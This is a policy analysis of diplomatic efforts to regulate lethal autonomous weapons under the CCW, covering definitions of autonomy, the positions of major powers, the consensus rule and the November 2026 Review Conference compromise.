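Bode and Watts saw the two tiers as a way to protect human control and keep the use of force understandable. Their version of the ban is ambiguous. Read literally, it covers any weapon capable of operating without human control, even if soldiers always supervise it. Yet in their report they recommended against using loitering munitions "functioning as AWS" (autonomous weapon systems) in populated areas, which would make little sense if such use were banned everywhere. Much of the ban's scope depends on whether setting a target type and a search area before launch counts as control.

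The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) does not use the term "two-tier" but has a similar structure. Its prohibitions are modest, because using a weapon that cannot be used lawfully is already unlawful. Most of the new detail is in the measures for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but these are only measures that states "should" take. This wording was also provisional, since the group treated nothing as agreed until everything was agreed.

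The text overlaps considerably with the two weapon studies. Under it, states should make sure operators understand what a weapon can and cannot do, provide understandable interfaces and reduce automation bias. They should also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through machine learning during use. But the text contains no general ban on machine learning in targeting and sets no minimum time for an operator to think. One measure would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objects", which seems to exclude people, but the text does not expressly ban targeting them.

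### Testing the text on the Harpy

The Harpy, an Israeli munition covered in the 2023 study, is a good test of the text's definition. Before launch, the operator chooses an area and the radar frequencies to look for. The Harpy, which has an advertised endurance of nine hours, flies there and searches for matching signals. If it detects one, it can dive at the source without further approval. If the radar goes silent, it can break off the attack and resume its search.

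The rolling text defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening during those tasks. The Harpy fits this definition even if a person chose the frequencies, because a weapon still counts when a human operator set the parameters of the target.

The result changes if a person has to approve the strike. The Harop, a later munition from the same company, also flies to its holding area by itself, but its operator then picks a target on the video feed, orders the attack, and can still call it off. If the Harop has no other way of attacking, it falls outside the definition even though it flies autonomously, because a person intervenes in both selecting and engaging the target.

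A munition whose software finds a tank and asks the operator to approve an attack also seems to fall outside the definition, because it cannot engage without that approval, even if the operator has three seconds to answer. If the same munition attacks unless the operator objects, it falls inside, because it can complete the attack without intervention. Bode and Watts found that approval and veto can be nearly the same under time pressure, yet they lead to opposite classifications here. A manufacturer could move a weapon out of the definition by adding an approval button, without giving the operator more time or information.

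Because of the word "can", however, a weapon with both an autonomous and a manual mode, as STM once advertised for the Kargu-2, arguably counts even when the operator approves every strike. The same goes for a Harpy with a datalink, as long as it keeps its autonomous mode. A government could reply that only the mode it fields should matter. Outsiders would struggle to check whether a weapon has an autonomous mode or whether that mode is fielded, since it may exist only in software.

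Falling under the definition doesn't make the Harpy illegal. A short search over open sea, limited to known military radar frequencies, could plausibly meet the text's requirements. A nine-hour search over a city would be much harder to justify. The seeker can identify a radar signal but not whether the radar stands next to a hospital, and the operator may have launched the Harpy long before anyone put the radar there. Under the text, states should limit the duration and area of a search, but it contains no figures, so they would have to judge each case themselves.

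### The American reply

The United States draws nearly the opposite lesson from existing weapons. It considers air defence systems to be examples of appropriate human-machine interaction. Bode and Watts quote a British minister who took a similar view, telling Parliament in 2014 that a person must authorise weapons release even with defensive systems such as the Phalanx, a gun that protects ships from missiles. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2020 that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control, because they operate within tight parameters, target munitions and allow a human override.

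This is a strong argument for the job these systems usually do, which is to stop objects such as a missile heading for a warship rather than to attack people. A crew working by hand may be too slow to stop such a missile. The accidents also support the critics' case less than they might seem to. The crew of the *Vincennes* got the altitude wrong even though the machine displayed it correctly. The missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 came from a launcher that was apparently working without its usual command and radar vehicles, and nobody has established which mode its crew was using. Better training and better links to civilian air traffic might have prevented some of these deaths without any reduction in autonomy.

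After the *Vincennes* disaster, the US Navy spent seven years studying the human factors and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays. This could be evidence that armed forces can fix poor human-machine interaction by themselves. But it also means that the interaction on the ship had not been appropriate, even though the system worked as designed and people decided to fire.

The American argument is weakest where it relies on the override. An operator who can stop an attack may not know enough to decide whether to stop it, and the airliner cases support Bode and Watts on this point. Extending the argument from air defence to loitering munitions is also risky, because these weapons search wide areas, may target people, and might circle a town for six hours, whereas a gun defending a ship may operate for only a few seconds.

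The rolling text leaves this dispute open. A Phalanx in automatic mode appears to meet the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, since it can detect and fire on a target by itself. But the GGE on LAWS reserved the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and air defence systems would be an obvious candidate.

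## The consensus rule and the case for negotiating elsewhere

The five researchers who signed the 2021 letter to the GGE's chair later argued in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) that China, Russia and the United States made agreement unlikely in a forum that works by consensus. They wanted other governments to take the lead and negotiate outside the GGE.

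They drew on the papers and statements that the three delegations gave the GGE, what each country was building and funding, and their own observation of the meetings. The observation contributes least. They used it most clearly when they remarked that the Chinese delegation showed no particular urgency about a binding instrument. Readers can't check that remark as they can the documents, but the documents contain only what governments chose to say in public.

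### What the three governments wanted

China supported a ban on a very narrow class of weapons. Its 2018 position paper listed five essential features:

- The weapon carries enough payload to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point during the task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

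Few armies would want such a weapon. The ban would not cover even the Harpy, because it attacks only particular radar signals and nothing in its published description suggests that it learns. China could therefore sign this ban and keep its own loitering munitions. Bode and colleagues mention three Chinese models that can reportedly fly by themselves and identify and locate targets.

The paper attributes China's support mostly to its rivalry with the United States. Chinese officials had warned that technologically advanced states might use autonomous weapons to "start a war or pursue hegemony", and a treaty could restrain those states. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference about motives, and a government can worry about civilians as well as a rival.

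Russia rejected any new rules. Its delegates argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, that the debate was "premature" because the weapons did not yet exist, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. They also wanted to keep existing systems out of the debate but, as the authors point out, cited experience with those systems to argue that autonomy makes weapons more precise.

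The United States opposed a prohibition but was willing to talk. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and American delegates said this term was flexible, with no single level fixed for every situation. The phrase let them discuss human control in Geneva without limiting what the Pentagon could develop. As competition with China and Russia grew, the delegation talked more about the benefits of autonomy. In 2018 it urged states to encourage innovation rather than "stigmatize or ban" the technology.

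Bode and colleagues overstated US opposition when they grouped the country with Russia, India and Israel as opponents of "any potential measures". The United States resisted new legal obligations, but the draft articles it submitted with six allies in 2023 included prohibitions.

### From consensus to veto

The paper's main claim about procedure is that Russia and the United States treated the consensus rule as "a de facto veto power". Governments that want an agreement can use the rule to get wording they can accept, but it also lets a government that doesn't want one reject every version.

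Many governments wanted the Review Conference of December 2021 to open treaty negotiations, but the only outcome everyone would accept was another round of discussion. In March and July 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian delegates raised procedural objections that delayed the GGE's substantive work. A CCW meeting also needs consensus to adopt its agenda, so a delegation can use up the time without having to argue against a treaty. These delays led more campaigners to call for an alternative process.

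The five authors build on Anna Nadibaidze's 2022 explanation of Russia's stance. They connect Russia's behaviour to its wish to modernise its forces with as few international limits as possible, and to its leaders' view of Russia as a great power. Nadibaidze's work also supports their prediction that Russia would not take part in a forum where it could not block proposals. If status matters this much, Moscow values the power to block for reasons beyond any particular weapon, and softer wording may not be enough to win its agreement. But ordinary military interest would lead to much the same behaviour, so we can't tell from Russia's votes and objections alone how much great-power identity influences it.

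The consensus rule explains why the CCW has no protocol on autonomous weapons. Even without the rule, though, a protocol would create duties only for the states that joined it. If the CCW had voted by majority in 2021, supporters of a treaty might have got their text, but Russia and the United States could still have stayed out.

### Two routes around the CCW

Bode and colleagues propose two alternatives. In the first, the UN General Assembly votes to open treaty negotiations. The Assembly can decide by a two-thirds majority, so a few opponents can't block the decision. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017 both came about this way.

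In the second, a group of states creates its own forum and writes a treaty there. Canada led such a process for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and Norway and Ireland did so for the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. The organisers can choose their own voting rules and build the conference around states that already share the aim. A General Assembly process would have broader UN backing, but it would include every opponent from the start.

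Either way, somebody has to lead, and the authors suggested that states from the Global South could do so, as many had been instrumental in negotiating the nuclear ban. The authors were open to a treaty, a political declaration or a guide to best practices. For the content, they pointed to the ICRC's two-tier approach and noted growing support for it, including a statement by 70 states to the General Assembly in October 2022.

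### A treaty without the main developers

The obvious objection to negotiating a treaty in another forum is that it would bind few of the states that matter. Israel and the United States, which both oppose binding rules, account for half of the loitering munitions in Bode and Watts's catalogue.

The authors agree that the major developers would probably not sign, but argue that a weapons treaty also works by stigmatizing the weapon. Nuclear-armed states and the allies they protect are unlikely to join the nuclear ban, and the authors quote a critic who thinks it puts no pressure on governments "convinced of the utility" of nuclear weapons. But the ban's supporters use it to make having the weapons harder to justify morally and politically. The authors see the landmine and cluster munition treaties as part of the same slow process, in which a weapon loses its legitimacy before its main owners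 give it up.

The nuclear ban doesn't help this argument much, because no nuclear-armed state has disarmed since the ban came into force in 2021. The landmine treaty is a better example. The United States never joined it, yet in 2022 limited its own use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula. In 2024 it sent such mines to Ukraine. The stigma against mines seems to have had some influence on US policy, but not enough to prevent the transfer when the mines looked useful in a war.

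In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. They cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined. The withdrawals came after the authors made their argument in 2023, and they weaken it, because states that had kept the rule came to feel exposed to a neighbour that hadn't. One can reply that only five of more than 160 members left, and that they had to justify leaving in public, which non-members never have to do. But governments near Russia would face the same choice over autonomous weapons, and drones are already central to the war in Ukraine.

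AutoNorms' own theory creates another problem. If norms grow out of how armed forces design and use weapons, then a treaty among states that don't make these weapons may change what diplomats consider acceptable without changing military routine. AutoNorms researchers partly concede this when they write that new principles will succeed only to the extent that they engage with norms that practice has already set. They don't explain how a treaty would engage with those norms in countries that refuse to join.

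Stigma also requires someone to show that a government broke the rule. Landmines leave physical evidence, but a video of a drone strike may not show whether a person chose the target. The authors acknowledge that verification would differ from the nuclear case, but they don't say how it would work. A treaty could still influence companies and exporters in the countries that join, or allies that have to operate together, which seems more realistic than hoping to shame Russia.

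### The case for staying

Japan argued for the CCW in the views it submitted to the UN in 2024. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, Japan said that rules need consensus to be effective in a severe security environment, and that all countries with advanced technology must take part. Without them, Japan could accept limits on its own weapons and get nothing in return from China, North Korea or Russia.

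The CCW has also banned a weapon before anyone used it. Its parties adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026. China has cited this protocol as a precedent for autonomous weapons.

Staying in the CCW only brings the major powers into the drafting, since they could agree to a protocol by consensus and then never ratify it. It still has a modest advantage, because Russia and the United States may find it harder to dismiss a text they helped write, and their officers might follow parts of it even if neither country ratifies it. But both can also weaken the text before they decide whether to join.

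### The GGE's last report

In September 2025, 42 states told the GGE in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of a weapon and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. It excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. A Harpy probably still fits this description, since its operator chooses neither the particular radar nor the moment of attack. Like the rolling text, the report calls for limits on attacks and measures against automation bias. It also calls on states to ensure that people can stop the weapon where feasible.

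This was more than the authors might have expected from the GGE in 2023. But the ICRC complained in a working paper that the group had agreed only on general principles of humanitarian law, not on specific prohibitions or restrictions. The final text omitted a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which the ICRC said had broad support. The rolling text of December 2025 had contained a version of that ban.

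### A week over one verb

On 29 October 2026, ahead of the Review Conference in November, the General Assembly's First Committee in New York adopted a draft resolution that called on CCW parties to move to negotiations. 日本時事新聞 reported 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained.

On 12 and 13 November, two annual meetings in Geneva on existing CCW protocols ended without adopting their agendas after a dispute over procedure. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted any state party to be able to stop the whole observer segment by alleging a breach. Russia's main target was the European Union, which had used its speaking time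 to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and the United States also objected to them, although it, like Russia, opposed a treaty.

The dispute carried over into the Review Conference, which opened on 16 November and never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. States continued the talks informally to get around Russia's veto. Russia also kept observers out, according to a Politico report summarised in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). When observers are excluded, academics who attend in that role, as the AutoNorms team did, can no longer watch the talks.

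The parties had several proposals for the GGE's next mandate:

| Mandate | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference documents | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
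| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that governments can update a non-binding text as technology and military practice change, and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven states answered that governments should settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of repeating the discussion.

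The title of Stop Killer Robots' midweek count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, gives the highest exact figure for support at the conference. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swissinfo extract that puts the number at nearly 100. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 163 votes in New York or the 42 signatures of 2025, because each group of states endorsed a different text.

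Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the majority's proposal was weakened. The account is detailed, though Løvold favours negotiating outside the CCW and relied partly on delegates' accounts of closed meetings. By Thursday evening delegations had put the operative parts in square brackets, which mark text that states haven't agreed, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the drafters tried a "framework protocol", then a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

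Even this did not commit anyone to a treaty. Russia still objected, reportedly to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the drafters had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed "prohibitions and restrictions". NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that negotiators announced the compromise an hour later, on 21 November.

Under the decision, the GGE is to produce an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". The instrument is to specify how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states can implement it. The GGE will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. Its 2028 report should recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group must also adopt that report by consensus, so a single delegation can block the recommendation.

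The 2021 mandate had already used the verb "elaborate", but only for possible measures. The GGE now had to elaborate a whole instrument. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules.

### How the 2023 analysis held up

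Bode and colleagues were right about Russia and the veto. In 2026, as in 2022, Russian delegates used procedure to delay substantive discussion, and then rejected a verb that would have created no legal duty by itself. This fits the great-power explanation, though Løvold also reports that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

Consensus also limits what the opponents of a treaty can obtain. The United States had asked for five years and an explicitly non-binding text, but it got two years and a text that might still become binding. Løvold is therefore only partly right that the United States, like Russia, got what it had sought.

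The focus on three powers left out much of the resistance. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a hybrid document, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. China was less prominent. Neither NPR nor Løvold names it among the obstacles, and its abstention in October fits the ambivalence the authors had described.

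Other governments moved the opposite way. In 2023 the authors listed Belgium and Ireland among the states that favoured a political or legal instrument other than a treaty. By November 2026 both were asking for a draft protocol within a year. But in the final hours they softened their position, as did Austria and Brazil. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that these countries feared leaving with nothing. The consensus rule thus put pressure on the states that wanted an agreement, but very little on the one that could do without it.

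The October vote suggests that a proposal for a General Assembly process could easily win a two-thirds majority. However, the resolution asked CCW parties to negotiate, so a government could have voted for it to keep the talks in the CCW. Voting to open a rival process, paying for it and sending diplomats to it would require more commitment than voting for this resolution did.

Shortly before the conference, Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munition treaties. This is close to what Bode and colleagues had proposed, and Norway has led such a process before. A government that adopted the idea would also have to decide whether to keep sending diplomats to the GGE, which meets again on 1 March 2027.
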